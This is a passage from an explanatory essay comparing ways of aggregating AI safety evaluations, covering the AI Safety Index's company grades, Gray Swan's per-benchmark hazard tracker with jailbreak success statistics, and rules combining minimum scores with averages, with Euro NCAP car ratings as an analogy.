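The AI Safety Index rates companies instead of models, and it combines results using both judgement and arithmetic. It has 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then takes an unweighted average of the six domain scores.

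Weighting domains equally can give their indicators unequal weights. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much toward the overall grade as each information sharing indicator.

In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI got a C with 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C with 2.01. Anthropic's grades ranged from B+ for information sharing down to D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. If that D+ had been a zero, Anthropic would still have averaged about 2.4 and received a C+ overall.

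Counting failures gives different results for the same companies. If the minimum is a C in every domain, Anthropic and OpenAI each fall below it in one domain, Google DeepMind in two, and the other six companies in all six. If one failure is allowed, only Anthropic and OpenAI pass. Under the any-failure rule, no company passes, because they all score below a C on existential safety.

An average distinguishes between companies that all do badly better than a count of failures does. Meta scored 1.32 and Mistral 0.33, but counting failures would rank them equally, with six failed domains each. Averaging also lets Meta show improvement without reaching a C in any domain, which suits an index meant to track progress every six months. Using the same average to decide on a release would be a mistake, because it doesn't assess a particular model and it lets good information sharing make up for weak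 preparation for catastrophe.

### Separate results for each hazard

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker shows results for each benchmark separately and gives no overall safety score. As of early December 2026, its front page lists 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan sorts the hazards into four catastrophic areas (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones, such as bias and data protection. Readers can see which hazards might deserve a veto, but Gray Swan leaves that decision to them.

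Uneven test coverage is a good reason not to publish a composite score. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results in its report, GPT-6.2 Sol has nine and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Averaging the available results would compare models on different tests, and a model could gain several points because nobody had yet run it on a difficult benchmark.

Counting failures has a similar problem, because the most thoroughly tested model has had the most chances of a false failure. A fair comparison has to use only the benchmarks run on every model.

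Reporting each benchmark separately still leaves averaging within each one. The jailbreak rates, for example, combine attacks of very different quality from public competitions that Gray Swan runs. In the figures on the front page, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) succeeded, and only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever succeeded. An average over attempts therefore describes a typical participant's chances better than those of the few skilled attackers, whom a developer worried about catastrophic misuse has to plan for.

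Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the results harder to game. Because of this secrecy, a developer whose model fails a benchmark may learn the failure rate but not exactly what went wrong.

### Minimums together with an average

Some rules require both a minimum average and a minimum score in every area. The university rule, which required an average of 6.0 and no grade below 5.0, was one example. A rule that requires an average of at least 80 and no score below 70 would block Model A, which averaged 85.2 but scored 40 on biological weapons, and release Model B, which scored 84 on everything. It would also block a model that scored exactly 70 on every hazard, even though the any-failure rule would release it.

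Car safety ratings are the best-known case. In 2009 Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, replaced its separate star ratings for the protection of adults, children and pedestrians with a single overall rating. Protecting adults in the car counted for half of the score, protecting children and pedestrians for a fifth each, and safety technology for a tenth. A car also had to reach a minimum in each area to earn a given number of stars.

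Those minimums stop a maker from neglecting one group of people. With the 2009 weights, a pass mark of 80 and no minimums, a car with perfect scores for adults, children and technology could pass with zero for pedestrians. Buyers might not object, since the pedestrians a car hits are seldom its owners. Similarly, most of the people put at risk by an AI model's weak biological safeguards are not its customers.

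Euro NCAP has since revised its areas and thresholds, and it publishes plans for stricter requirements years in advance, which limits the ratchet effect. Jailbreak tests are harder to plan this way than crash tests, because attackers look for a model's weakest point and a newly published technique can make a model that has already passed easier to break. An AI rating system based on Euro NCAP's would need fresh attacks and would have to retest old models against them.

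Adding a required average changes what developers do once they have met the minimums. In the earlier budget example, the developer needed 23 units to raise three scores to the minimum of 0.80. If the rule also requires an average of 0.85, the developer needs another 1.5 units and will put them all into the first hazard, where each unit raises the score most, bringing that score to 0.95. High scores can still compensate for lower ones, but only above the minimums, so the third hazard can't fall back to 0.40.

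The extra condition also blocks few additional safe models when tests are noisy. In the example with ten noisy tests, the safe model met every minimum about 60% of the time. Also requiring an average of at least 75 lowers its chance of passing by at most about two percentage points, so the minimums still cause nearly all of the false blocks.
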